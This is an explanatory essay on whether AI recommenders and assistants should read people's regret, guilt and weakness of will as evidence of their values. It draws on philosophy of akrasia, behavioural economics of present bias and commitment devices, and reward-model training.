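# Should AI learn from human guilt, regret and weakness of will as evidence about values?

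## What regret, guilt and weakness of will are, and what they might show

People often do what they think they should not do, and many regret it or feel guilty afterwards. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how people can act against their own judgment. The matter has recently become practical too, because AI assistants and the systems that recommend videos, posts and products learn what to offer people largely from what those people do. If some of what people do goes against what they care about, a system that follows their choices will serve them badly. Their regret might help correct this, depending on what regret is evidence of.

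Suppose Maya resolves to stop watching videos at 11 pm but watches until 1 am. The next morning she says she hates having done it, and that night she does it again. A system built to serve her has a log of four hours of video past her own limit to weigh against that one remark, which it may never receive. This evidence fits three different conclusions. Maya may like the videos more than the sleep and find it more comfortable to say otherwise. She may care more about the sleep and keep failing to act on it. Or the resolution may have been a poor one, because those two hours are the only ones in the day she has to herself.

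Three terms help distinguish the possibilities. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses, regardless of what the person says or feels about the choice. At midnight Maya's revealed preference is for another video. An *endorsed value* is something a person cares about and, on reflection, wants as a guide. A person's *better judgement* is their own verdict, all things considered, on which option is best. *Weakness of Will* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the phrase does not mean a superior judgement, so Maya's better judgement can be wrong.

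### Acting against one's own judgement

*Akrasia*, from a Greek word for lack of mastery, means acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. Suppose that at 11:05 Maya thinks that going to bed would be best, all things considered, but she freely and intentionally plays the next video. She is akratic in the strict sense if she still holds that judgement while she acts against it.

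Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. In the *Protagoras* he maintains that people do not stay on one course while they believe a better one is open to them, so Maya at 11:05 must have thought the video the better option. Aristotle objected that this contradicts how things appear. Tappolet's *Self-control and Akrasia* explains that, for him, the akratic person and the self-controlled person feel the same wayward appetites, but only the self-controlled person resists them. Yet Aristotle conceded less than he seems to, because his akratic person has knowledge of the right act without using it, rather like someone asleep or drunk. If Maya is fully aware that she should stop, she hardly fits his account.

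In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare defended a view close to Socrates's. For Hare, sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, so a person who can do it but doesn't has not fully made the judgement. On this view, in any apparent counterexample the person either really can't do it or means by "I ought to" only that other people think so. Both surely happen, but an example from J. L. Austin suggests that there are other cases too. An ice cream dessert is served at High Table with one segment per diner, and Austin takes two without snatching or losing control of himself. People often give in to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". Maya's case looks much like this one.

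Donald Davidson gave the problem its modern form in 1970. He thought it certain that akrasia occurs, yet he also found two principles very plausible which seem to rule it out:

- If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
- If a person judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

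The second principle ties judgement to wanting and the first ties wanting to action, so together they seem to rule out Maya's staying up while judging that bed is better. Davidson explained how this is possible by distinguishing two judgements. "All things considered, bed is better" is a judgement about how the reasons add up, while "Bed is better", without that qualification, is a conclusion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the first judgement to the position of a detective who sees that all the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it. Maya can make the first judgement without drawing the conclusion, and Davidson's two principles apply only to the conclusion, so she does not contradict herself. She is still irrational, because by her own standards the first judgement gives her enough reason to draw the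 conclusion and go to bed.

Many later philosophers thought Davidson allowed too small a gap between judgement and action. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend, without qualification, that it would be best to abstain, and admits that he is drinking anyway. If Sam is possible, judging and wanting must be less closely tied than Davidson supposed. Alfred Mele explains that the strength of a desire can fail to match the person's own assessment of its object, for instance when the reward is very near. The less closely people's acts follow their judgements, the less an observer can learn about those judgements by watching the acts.

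### Changes of mind, broken resolutions and compulsion

Maya may change her mind at 11 pm, deciding that another video is worth it, and change it back in the morning. If so, she isn't akratic. In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum asks why anyone should prefer the akratic description to a change of mind followed by regret. The psychologist George Ainslie's work on how people value rewards more as they get closer would predict both changes.

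Tenenbaum answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who has a famous client. The lawyer understands very well why it would be wrong and stupid to gossip about the case, and has resisted many times, but tells the story at a party and regrets it at once. To call this a change of mind, one has to suppose that the lawyer dropped a settled, well-founded judgement for reasons the lawyer could see were bad, learned nothing new, and returned to the judgement a moment later. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a clumsier explanation. The argument applies to Maya to the extent that her judgement is as stable and well founded as the lawyer's. Her resolution beforehand and her disgust afterwards are some evidence that it is. But her slip lasts two hours and happens again the next night, which makes it easier to believe that her view at midnight differs from her view at breakfast.

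Richard Holton argued that philosophers had misidentified weakness of will. He defines it as *resolution failure*, which is giving up too easily an intention formed to withstand temptation. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes the central phrase of his definition, "unreasonable revision of a contrary inclination defeating intention". In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton remarks that the old puzzle then goes away, since nobody finds it mysterious that a later desire can overcome an earlier resolution. Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, can occur without resolution failure, and vice versa. A smoker who thinks it best to quit but never resolves to is akratic without breaking a resolution. If Maya persuades herself at 11 pm that a hard day makes tonight an exception, she no longer acts against her judgement at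 that moment, but she still gives in to the very inclination her resolution was meant to defeat.

A person can abandon a resolution without doing so "too easily". Someone who plans a five-mile run and breaks a leg that morning shows no weakness by staying at home. Holton accepts that no purely descriptive test separates reasonable revisions from unreasonable ones, so a log of Maya's intended and actual bedtimes cannot establish resolution failure by itself. Somebody has to judge whether she should have kept to her resolution.

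Ordinary speakers do not draw these lines sharply. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) discusses surveys by Mele in which 80% of respondents agreed that a smoker who thought quitting best but never decided to quit showed some weakness of will. When Mele instead asked about the opposite statement, only 58% rejected it. In May and Holton's first experiment, 74% saw weakness in a character who acted against both a judgement and a resolution, 50% in characters who acted against only one, and a minority in a character who acted against neither. They also found later that people apply the label more readily to bad acts, and concluded that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster of features. So when Maya calls herself weak, a listener does not yet know whether she acted against her judgement, a resolution, both or neither.

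If Maya could not have stopped watching, she acted under *compulsion* and not freely, so her watching reveals little about what she prefers. One proposed sign of compulsion, which goes back to Gary Watson, is that the person acts to get rid of a desire and has no interest in satisfying it. Addiction is hard to classify. Nick Heather counts it as a special kind of akrasia, in which people act against both their present judgement and their past resolutions. Edmund Henden distinguishes it from akrasia, partly because cues people are unaware of can set off a relapse and addicts may keep taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure.

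### Regret, guilt and their relatives

*Regret* is the painful thought that one would have done better to choose otherwise. Priest, in *Reasonable Regret*, holds that it requires both the discomfort and the judgement. A robot that hits someone on the head, registers an error and adjusts its arm has only the judgement. Regret is a candidate for evidence about values because of that judgement. Happy people may have no thought in common, whereas people who feel regret all wish that something in their past had gone differently. But *Reasons for Regret* argues that the thought "how much better if I had done otherwise" fits its examples of accidental actions as well as its examples of weak-willed ones.

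*Disappointment* is similar to regret, but people who feel it compare what happened with what they had expected from the option they took, rather than with the option they turned down. Maya is disappointed if the videos were dull, and feels regret if she wishes she had slept. A recommender's developers would want to know which she feels, because disappointment is a reason to recommend better videos and regret is a reason to recommend fewer.

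Psychologists usually add that people feel regret only about choices they made freely and feel responsible for. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, tested this in two studies of 336 participants each, using stories about a woman who faces an important career decision. When she chose freely, participants attributed strong regret to her only if things turned out badly. When circumstances forced her choice, they attributed strong regret to her even if things turned out well. Participants were imagining someone else's feelings, so the result may reflect how people use the word "regret" as much as the emotion itself. Still, it is evidence against reading every report of regret as an admission that one chose freely and badly.

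*Guilt* is the painful sense of having done wrong or broken a rule one feels bound by. It overlaps heavily with regret, and the clearest difference is who gets hurt. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor, where either they or their mother trips in the dark and breaks a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.3 for one's own foot and 7.8 for the mother's, while regret was 6.3 and 7.2, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The sample was small, and participants reported a fair amount of guilt even over their own foot, so the distinction isn't sharp. By this measure, Maya's complaint about her lost sleep is mainly regret, and she would feel more guilt if she were too tired to look after her child. *Remorse* adds to guilt a wish to repair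 the wrong, by apologising or making amends, which only the wrongdoer can do.

A system can respond only to the regret that people express, and people don't always express regret to report a judgement. Summerville and Buchanan, in *Functions of personal experience and of expression of regret* (2014), proposed that private and public regret serve different functions, and examined how far each helps people learn from mistakes and how far it helps them feel close to others. If Maya groans about her night to a tired colleague, she may be offering sympathy more than reporting a judgement. She may also feel regret and tell nobody. Regret, guilt and reports of weakness of will, taken together as data about a person, are *self-critical signals*, and the evidence a system gets from any of them depends on what people express and why.

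### How AI systems learn from people

AI systems learn about people mostly from records of behaviour and from quick verdicts. A recommender logs what Maya clicks, how long she watches, whether she comes back and sometimes how she rates a video. Its developers train it to predict these signals and rank videos by the predictions. Developers of chat assistants rely more on comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person picking answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Further training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers. Most of this feedback arrives before the consequences do. A click comes before the video, and watch time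 ends with the session. Someone comparing two answers about a debt decides within minutes, and often the debt is not theirs. Developers have good reasons to use quick feedback. It is cheap to collect, plentiful and tied to a specific output, whereas the effects of Maya's late night appear the next day, away from the app, mixed with the effects of everything else she did.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. A formula that adds up only the rewards inside each clip favours the car that is about to crash. The paper proposes scoring clips by "regret" instead, which in machine learning means a shortfall in performance against the best available actions and involves no feeling. In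 a simple grid-world driving task, this formula predicted people's actual comparisons better. People seem to look past the end of the clip when they can see what is coming. When they cannot, the remedy would be to go back and ask them for *hindsight feedback*, a rating of an AI's help that a person gives after seeing how things turned out.

### Values, welfare and permission

Even with feedback from every hour of Maya's day, a system's developers would still have to ask separately what she values, what is good for her, and what the system may do about it. Maya might value her late hours, endorse them on reflection, and still damage her health by keeping them. Sleep might be good for her even if she cared nothing for it. May and Holton's surveys include a character, Carl, who has always wanted to go skydiving but thinks he shouldn't, on his doctor's advice. His wish bears on what he values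 and the doctor's advice on what is good for him, but neither gives anyone else permission to stop him.

*Paternalism* is interfering with or steering a person's choice for their own good without their consent. A system that locked Maya out at 11 pm unasked would be paternalistic even if it were right about her values and her health. If she asks for the lock, the system has her permission and doesn't need a theory of what she values. Her regret is most directly evidence about her values. It is evidence about her welfare only as far as she is a good judge of what harms her, and it gives a system little authority to act until she asks it to.

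There are four competing views on how to read Maya's values from two such nights. One is that choices show values best, so what she does at midnight is better evidence than what she says at breakfast. Another is that regret and guilt show the values a person endorses, while the midnight choice is largely due to *present bias*, the extra weight people give to what happens now over everything later. A third is that a weak-willed act can be wiser than the judgement it goes against, as in *inverse akrasia*, where the act is right and the judgement is wrong. Finally, some researchers hold that neither choices nor regrets show values without a *normative assumption* about which parts of behaviour express values and which are error, and that nobody can deduce this assumption from behaviour.

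## The view that choices show values best

After a few nights Maya knows that if she watches until 1 am she will lose two hours of sleep and most of the next morning, and she does it again. She gives up nothing by telling someone at breakfast that she hates having done it. Many economists therefore trust her choice at midnight over her remark at breakfast. Because choosing means giving something up, an observer learns from a choice that the person, at that moment, wanted what they got at least as much as what they gave up, but learns from a remark only what the person was willing to say.

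This argument doesn't assume that Maya is lying. In a 2018 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan compares "I can't stop drinking" with "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else. People say "can't" because "don't want to" is rude, and they hardly notice that it isn't literally true. Maya's "I couldn't stop watching" might be the same kind of remark.

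Regret may have a social use. *Theories of Regret*, an online post that its author calls armchair speculation, starts from the observation that people seem oddly unmotivated to avoid acts that predictably make them miserable. If regret existed only to teach people to behave differently, we would expect them to learn faster. The post suggests that regret also persuades onlookers that the behaviour will change, and that some people feel and show regret without changing, because the display is enough to calm everyone down. On this account the suffering is real, so even sincere regret would not show that it guides what a person does. The post offers no data, and it covers only acts that hurt the person through other people's disapproval. It therefore fits an employee who is late and apologises warmly every week better than it fits Maya, who loses the sleep whether or not anyone disapproves.

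Developers who decide that some of Maya's choices don't count need a rule for picking out which, and they have to defend that rule because it may come from their own values. Caplan's favourite example is the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 vote to take homosexuality off its list of mental illnesses. In his telling, the medical science had not changed, only the psychiatrists' moral judgement or their willingness to voice it. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI system that follows revealed preferences works with data it can get, and that economists have studied the method for decades. A system that follows the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational needs a "corrective lens", and then it no longer relies on observation alone. Gabriel still does not conclude that AI should follow choices, because people choose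 things that harm them and people with few opportunities learn to want less.

### Addiction as a preference

Addiction looks like the worst case for trusting choices, and economists have taken it on directly. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled the addict as a consistent planner. What a person gets out of a drug today depends on today's dose, *c*, and on a stock of past use, *S*, which changes according to

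S(next period) = (1 − d) × S(now) + c(now)

where *d* is the share of the stock that wears off each period. A larger stock makes the person worse off overall, through tolerance and ill health, but it also makes the next dose more attractive. The planner foresees both effects and picks the path with the highest total satisfaction, counting later satisfaction at a steady discount. The drug is addictive for this person if the extra pull of the next dose outweighs the extra harm it will do later. The model accounts for some familiar facts, such as stressful events setting off addictions and heavy users quitting all at once. It also predicts that people will cut down today if they learn that the price will rise next year.

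In Becker and Murphy's model, an addict can be very unhappy, but would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away. Such a person might regret the divorce that started the drinking, or wish to be someone who could drink lightly. The model leaves out people who drink against their own plans. Evidence that addicts look ahead does not rule out such people. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), found that smokers cut down after governments announced tax rises but before the rises took effect. They also showed, however, that smokers with present bias would do the same.

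Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, followed the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz in extending the idea from addiction to most of what psychiatrists treat. Economists explain behaviour by constraints (what people are able to do) and preferences (what they want). Flu is mostly a constraint, because it limits what a person can do. Caplan argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, including a career and a family. For doubtful cases, he proposes asking whether a change of incentives alone would change the behaviour. Most alcoholics would stop drinking if someone held a gun to their head, but a paralysed man still could not walk. Much milder incentives also work. Drug use falls when prices rise, and many heavy users stop when a treatment programme pays them a moderate sum to stay clean. Caplan calls the regret that alcoholics express "an excellent way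 to deflect social and legal sanctions".

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has been replying to this for years. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), he recalls having shingles, a viral infection that made him scratch himself constantly. He would have stopped if threatened with a gun, so by Caplan's test shingles gave him a new preference for scratching. By the same test, a migraine is a preference for dark rooms and groaning. In a later reply, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander asks readers to hold their breath. At every moment it feels possible to go on for one more second, yet hardly anyone could last three minutes for any reward, and there is no obvious point where "won't" turns into "can't".

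Caplan and Alexander are arguing mainly about what counts as a disease, but Alexander's reply also draws a distinction that is useful for thinking about values. "Goals" are preferences a person wants to have, and "urges" are preferences the person would rather be without. He imagines a woman who has looked forward to her child's wedding for years and gets a migraine just before it. If her wish to go has a strength of 100 and her wish to stay in a dark room has a strength of 200, she stays at home and is miserable about it. A death threat with a strength of 9,999 would make her go. We could infer from this that she was able to go, but not whether she cared more about the wedding or the dark room.

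Maya, too, would surely be in bed by 11 for $10,000, so she is probably not acting under compulsion. But akrasia is by definition free action, so a person can pass Caplan's test every time and still be akratic. The test separates people who can stop from people who can't, but it doesn't show which of those who can stop think they should.

Caplan therefore also needs to show that the regret is mostly talk. Alexander (2015), in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, objects with the case of a man who gives up drinking, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day, attempts suicide out of embarrassment, and then goes back to the meetings. If he simply prefers to drink, he is going to absurd lengths to hide it. Caplan, in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, answers that people often feel remorse and wish they had other preferences without being ill.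 Judas betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself, and nobody concludes that he had a disease. This is a fair reply about disease, but it concedes a good deal about values, because Judas's remorse is a natural reason to think he cared about something that his betrayal did not show.

Caplan and Alexander disagree less on this than their titles suggest. In his original article, Caplan allows that a model of divided selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but not the hard-core addict who wants to be left alone. Alexander thinks that most people with addictions want to be rid of them, or at least of the worst parts. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how many people are of each kind, and neither settles it with data.

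### No rational self inside the person

Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices are inconsistent and try to correct for this. They ask what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat the answer as the person's true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification*. They think it wrongly assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a faulty shell of ordinary psychology. Nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to think, or why its preferences would be consistent.

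In their examples, people choose inconsistently, but it is unclear which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. The result doesn't show which choice better reflects what the workers really want.

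Infante and his co-authors imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find that these facts don't settle which is better, all things considered. If so, he makes no error of reasoning when he takes whichever one the display makes more tempting, just as Joe does. Then, even with all of Joe's errors removed, there would be no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

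This is a strong argument against a developer who announces that "the real Maya" wants to sleep. Without her tiredness and the pull of the next video, there may be no fact about how she ranks rest against her only free hours. The argument is weaker against someone who simply listens to her, because Maya has reached a verdict and states it, whereas Joe has no view about cake and fruit apart from his choices. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model of two systems in conflict is perhaps reasonable for the drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Others think that purification can be defended without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and so does not require a flawless reasoner inside. Maya's attitudes do not fit together, but she could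 make them fit by dropping either the videos or the resolution, so an observer would need some further reason to prefer one of these changes.

The critique is also a problem for the view that choices reveal values. If Joe's pick depends on the layout of the counter, it is poor evidence of what he cares about. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, accepts this and defends choice on other grounds. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. A menu that adds options to another menu offers at least as much opportunity, even to someone whose preferences change by the hour. By this standard, a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit serves Joe better than one that sells only fruit. Sugden has in mind a person who treats all their choices as their own, including the ones that conflict.

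The criterion doesn't claim that the cake improves Joe's life, so his regretting the cake doesn't refute it. It can therefore protect choices without treating them as evidence of welfare. It gives a system a reason to leave the late videos available to Maya without implying that she values them more than sleep. It helps less with two decisions that a recommender's developers have to make. They must put something at the top of the screen, just as something must go at the front of the counter, and the number of options doesn't determine what. They must also decide whether to grant Maya's request for a lock at 11 pm, which would use one opportunity to remove another.

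### Would people with sincere regrets pay to bind themselves?

A lock of this kind is a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. Caplan thinks the small market for such devices is evidence against divided selves. If divided selves mattered much, he writes, stickK.com, where people sign contracts to reach their goals, "would be a tech giant, rather than a rounding error". The argument is good in principle. People who sincerely expect to do what they will regret have a reason to pay to prevent it. Paying would also meet the economists' own standard, since it costs something, and people can do it calmly and in advance. If commitment devices worked as hoped, people's use of them would be a cleaner measure of endorsed values than regret.

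Researchers who offer people commitment contracts usually find takers. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) count 33 studies of these contracts, on saving, health and work. In one, by Frank Schilbach, between 31% and 55% of participants chose a payment that depended on staying sober over the same payment with no conditions. Someone with no worries about self-control would gain nothing from the condition, so economists have often taken such choices as proof that people know their own weakness.

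Carrera and her colleagues tested this reading on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who filled in an online questionnaire and then had their visits tracked for four weeks. One question offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the participant came at least 12 times, and others set the minimum at 8 or 16. The new step was to offer the reverse too, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the participant came 11 times or fewer, with matching versions for 7 and 15. The researchers picked one question at random to count for real, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

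The contracts for more visits were popular, with 64% of participants taking the one for 8 visits, 49% the one for 12 and 32% the one for 16. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and about 4 among people who had not. But between 27% and 34% of participants also took the contracts for *fewer* visits, which makes the study harder to read as a success for commitment. Nearly half of those who chose a "more" contract also chose the "fewer" contract at the same threshold, and people who took one kind were more likely to take the other.

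No one can sensibly want to commit both to going at least 12 times and to going at most 11. Carelessness does not seem to explain these choices, since only 3.5% of participants failed an attention check, and excluding those who failed any such check barely changed the results. Nor were these mostly people for whom the "fewer" contract made no difference, because those who expected to go well above the limit were nearly as likely to take it. The researchers suggest that people find such contracts hard to value, and that some like saying yes to offers or assume a contract must be good because someone is offering it. Even random errors can create a lot of apparent demand. If 5% of people really want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, 14% will take it, and most of them will not want it.

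Another part of the study further weakens the case for using commitment as a measure of values. Participants predicted an average of 11.5 visits without any reward, but those who got no reward averaged 7.2. The researchers showed some participants a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated by about one visit a week. This made people's predictions more realistic, and fewer of them took the contracts for more visits. That makes sense, because people who expect to fail expect to lose the $80. Of those who took up the contract, 35% missed their target. The researchers estimated that people who took the 12-visit contract ended up worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 each, but they treated the preferences people have in advance as the ones that matter, which is part of what is in dispute.

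These findings also undercut Caplan's argument. Carrera and her colleagues show mathematically that people who know they have a self-control problem will often refuse to bind themselves, because life is uncertain and they value flexibility. In one simple case, if going to the gym is more trouble than it is worth at least one time in five, nobody who expects to discount later benefits by a fifth or less wants any contract. Maya might refuse to stake $80 on being in bed by 11 because her sister sometimes calls late. So neither stickK's small size nor high take-up of contracts in an experiment shows whether people's regrets are sincere.

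The gym researchers do have a better measure. Suppose someone expects to visit eight times at the current reward. Raising the reward by $1 a visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $10 for the increase, the extra $2 is what she would pay to make herself go more often. By this measure, participants valued each additional future visit at an average of $1.78 beyond the reward itself. As expected, the measure rose when people learned how much they had been overestimating their visits. But it is reliable only as an average. A third of the individual estimates were negative, probably through error, so a developer could use it to learn something about a thousand users but very little about a single user like Maya.

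People's choices to commit themselves may be better evidence of their values once they have experience with the commitment. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan found that data-entry workers who took up contracts also tended to show signs of inconsistency over time, but this link appeared only after they had used the contracts repeatedly. In a study by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, 59% of participants accepted a free commitment, though only 33% showed present bias in their work decisions. Demand fell sharply when the commitment had a small price. So if Maya accepts a lock because an app offers it, that is weak evidence of what she endorses. It is much better evidence if she pays to renew the lock after a month of finding it annoying.

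### People who predict the lapse and fight it

The view that choices show values best has the most trouble explaining people who predict their lapse, resist it and disown it afterwards. The disowning alone could be empty talk. That explanation fits less well when someone warns a friend on Monday that she will give in on Thursday, since admitting that she saw it coming makes a poor excuse. It hardly explains the resistance, which can take a great deal of time and effort. A man who goes to meetings for three years to stop drinking is making choices too, and by the economists' own standard those choices should count for more than anything he says about his drinking.

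Someone who thinks choices show values best can reply that such a person has different preferences at different times, each of them genuine when acted on. That may be true, but suppose Maya gives her phone to her flatmate at 9 pm and gets it back at midnight. Both are choices, and each required her to give something up, so anyone who trusts choices needs a further reason to favour the midnight one.

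## The view that regret and guilt show the values a person endorses

Suppose Maya gives her phone to her flatmate at 9 pm, takes it back at midnight to watch videos, and at breakfast wishes she hadn't. People who treat regret as evidence of values think the 9 pm choice is the one she endorses, because she planned it and later wished she had kept to it. They can accept that she freely wanted to watch the videos at midnight, but they deny that wanting something, even enough to act on it, is the same as endorsing it.

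### Desires that people want to be rid of

Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People want to do things, and they also have desires about what they want. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants to stay clean. He wants the desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him, and Frankfurt calls this further want a *second-order volition*. He acts on the craving anyway. Frankfurt says that "a force other than his own" moves this addict, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College.

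Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with a *wanton*, who may be just as torn between taking the drug and staying clean but doesn't care which desire wins. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt also counted animals and children as wantons. Records of the two addicts' doses might be identical, but their feelings afterwards would differ, because the unwilling addict thinks the wrong desire won and the wanton has no view about which should have. Regret therefore seems to show which desire a person sides with.

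Gary Watson drew a similar distinction in "Free Agency" (1975), but between wanting and valuing. For Watson, to value something is to judge it good, and people sometimes want things they do not value at all. One of his examples is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in doing it, so the strength of the urge doesn't affect what she thinks she should do. Maya's case is milder because she sees some good in the videos, but she wants them more than she values them.

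Watson also raised the standard objection to Frankfurt. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needs to explain why it should represent what the person really wants when the craving does not. Suppose Maya wants to stop wanting the videos, but also wishes she were less strict with herself in the evenings. If the higher desire always takes priority, her wish to be less strict overrides her wish to stop, unless a still higher desire overrides both. Either the series of higher desires never ends, or it ends with a desire whose authority needs another explanation.

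Frankfurt first replied that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no higher-level question remains about whether they endorse it. That sounds arbitrary, and he later compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has checked the answer and has no reason to doubt it can stop, even though another check is always possible. Later still, he said it was enough for a person to be satisfied with a desire, meaning they have no wish to change it. But exhausted or depressed people may have no wish to change anything. Watson instead grounded a desire's authority in what the person judges good, and Michael Bratman grounded it in the person's plans and policies. Maya's policy of watching no videos after 11 organizes her weeks in a way that a midnight craving does not, so it has a better claim to be her own.

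The regress is a serious problem for a theory of what makes a desire truly someone's own, but it matters less to someone who only wants evidence. The developers of Maya's video app need to know whether she still sides with her resolution after thinking about it, not which desire has final authority. If she also thinks she is too strict with herself, she can tell them that too.

### What people learn from their own regret

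Watson later conceded that people can judge something good without caring much about it, and can care about things they don't judge good. White (2017) argues in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* that this makes regret useful, since it can show what people care about when their judgements don't.

White's example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with a colleague, Miss Kenton, because he thinks it would be beneath the dignity of a great butler. Years later, when she is married, she admits that she has sometimes imagined sharing her life with him, and his heart breaks. Stevens was not weak-willed, because he did what his professed values required. Neither his choices nor his stated values would therefore have shown an observer how much she mattered to him. On White's reading, Stevens himself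 finds out only through his regret, whereas the unwilling addict already knew which of his conflicting desires he endorsed.

People can regret a choice that wasn't wrong, even by their own standards. White starts from a claim by the philosopher Carla Bagnoli that people who regret a choice still value an option they turned down. Bagnoli describes Jackie, who is equally drawn to modern dance and architecture and equally good at both. Jackie will feel some regret whichever career she picks. Her regret shows that she values the other career, but not that she values it more than the one she chose.

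This suggests checking Maya's regret by asking her about the early nights too. If she regrets staying up but never regrets going to bed at 11, she seems to endorse going to bed early. If she misses her free hours after an early night as much as she misses sleep after a late one, she is more like Jackie. An app that asked her only after late nights could not distinguish these two cases.

White also has doubts about regret, especially the regret people expect to feel. In an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Emily is a chemistry doctoral student who has always judged that she should finish her degree. She is restless and sad, but she puts this down to temptation and expects to regret quitting. White imagines that Emily quits on impulse and is surprised to feel no regret. She had expected to feel it because she had a mistaken idea of herself. People are often wrong about what they value,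 and they also change, so White trusts regret more when it comes after the act. Even then, it can vary with circumstances. Someone who stayed late at work to finish an article may be glad they did when they win a fellowship, but regret it later when friendships have faded.

White also distinguishes regret about acting out of character from regret about one's character. Maya might regret how she acted last night because she doesn't usually act that way, or because she often does and wishes she were different. In the second case, her regret is better evidence of who she wants to be than of what she cares about now.

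### Present bias

Economists can reach much the same view without any theory of the self. In their standard model of present bias, a person values a series of events as

value = (what happens now) + β × (δ × next period + δ² × the period after + …)

δ discounts an outcome by the same proportion for each period of delay, so by itself it never makes anyone reverse a plan. β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias, also discounts everything that isn't happening now. It can make someone reverse a plan because this extra discount no longer applies to an event once it arrives.

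Suppose that two more hours of video give Maya a pleasure of 6 tonight and a cost of 10 tomorrow. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1 and β be one half. Her verdict on staying up then depends on when she gives it:

- Planning a day ahead, she discounts both the pleasure and the cost: 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2.
- At the moment of choice, she discounts only the cost: 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1.
- Afterwards, if she gives both equal weight: 6 − 10 = −4.

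So Maya decides against the videos, watches them, and regrets it, all without learning anything new about videos or sleep. A system that sees only her choice infers that staying up has positive value for her, when by her own later reckoning it leaves her worse off by 4. More nights of the same data will make the system more confident in this mistake.

If the downside of staying up is 10, she does it whenever the pleasure exceeds 5, so the system can infer from her staying up that the pleasure was more than 5. But beforehand and afterward, she approves only if the pleasure exceeds 10. She stays up for a series finale worth 12 to her and doesn't regret it. The log looks the same as for a night worth 6, which she does regret, but the system can tell the two nights apart by her remark at breakfast.

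Someone still has to explain why the −4 should count for more than the +1. Economists often stipulate that it does. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016) point out in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi did so when they took smokers' long-run preferences as their standard of welfare. In *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) list proposals for deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences is authentic. A follower of Jeremy Bentham would choose the preference that produces the most pleasure overall. Robert Nozick favoured the one a person holds for most of the time, and Jon Elster favoured the one that can act strategically against the other.

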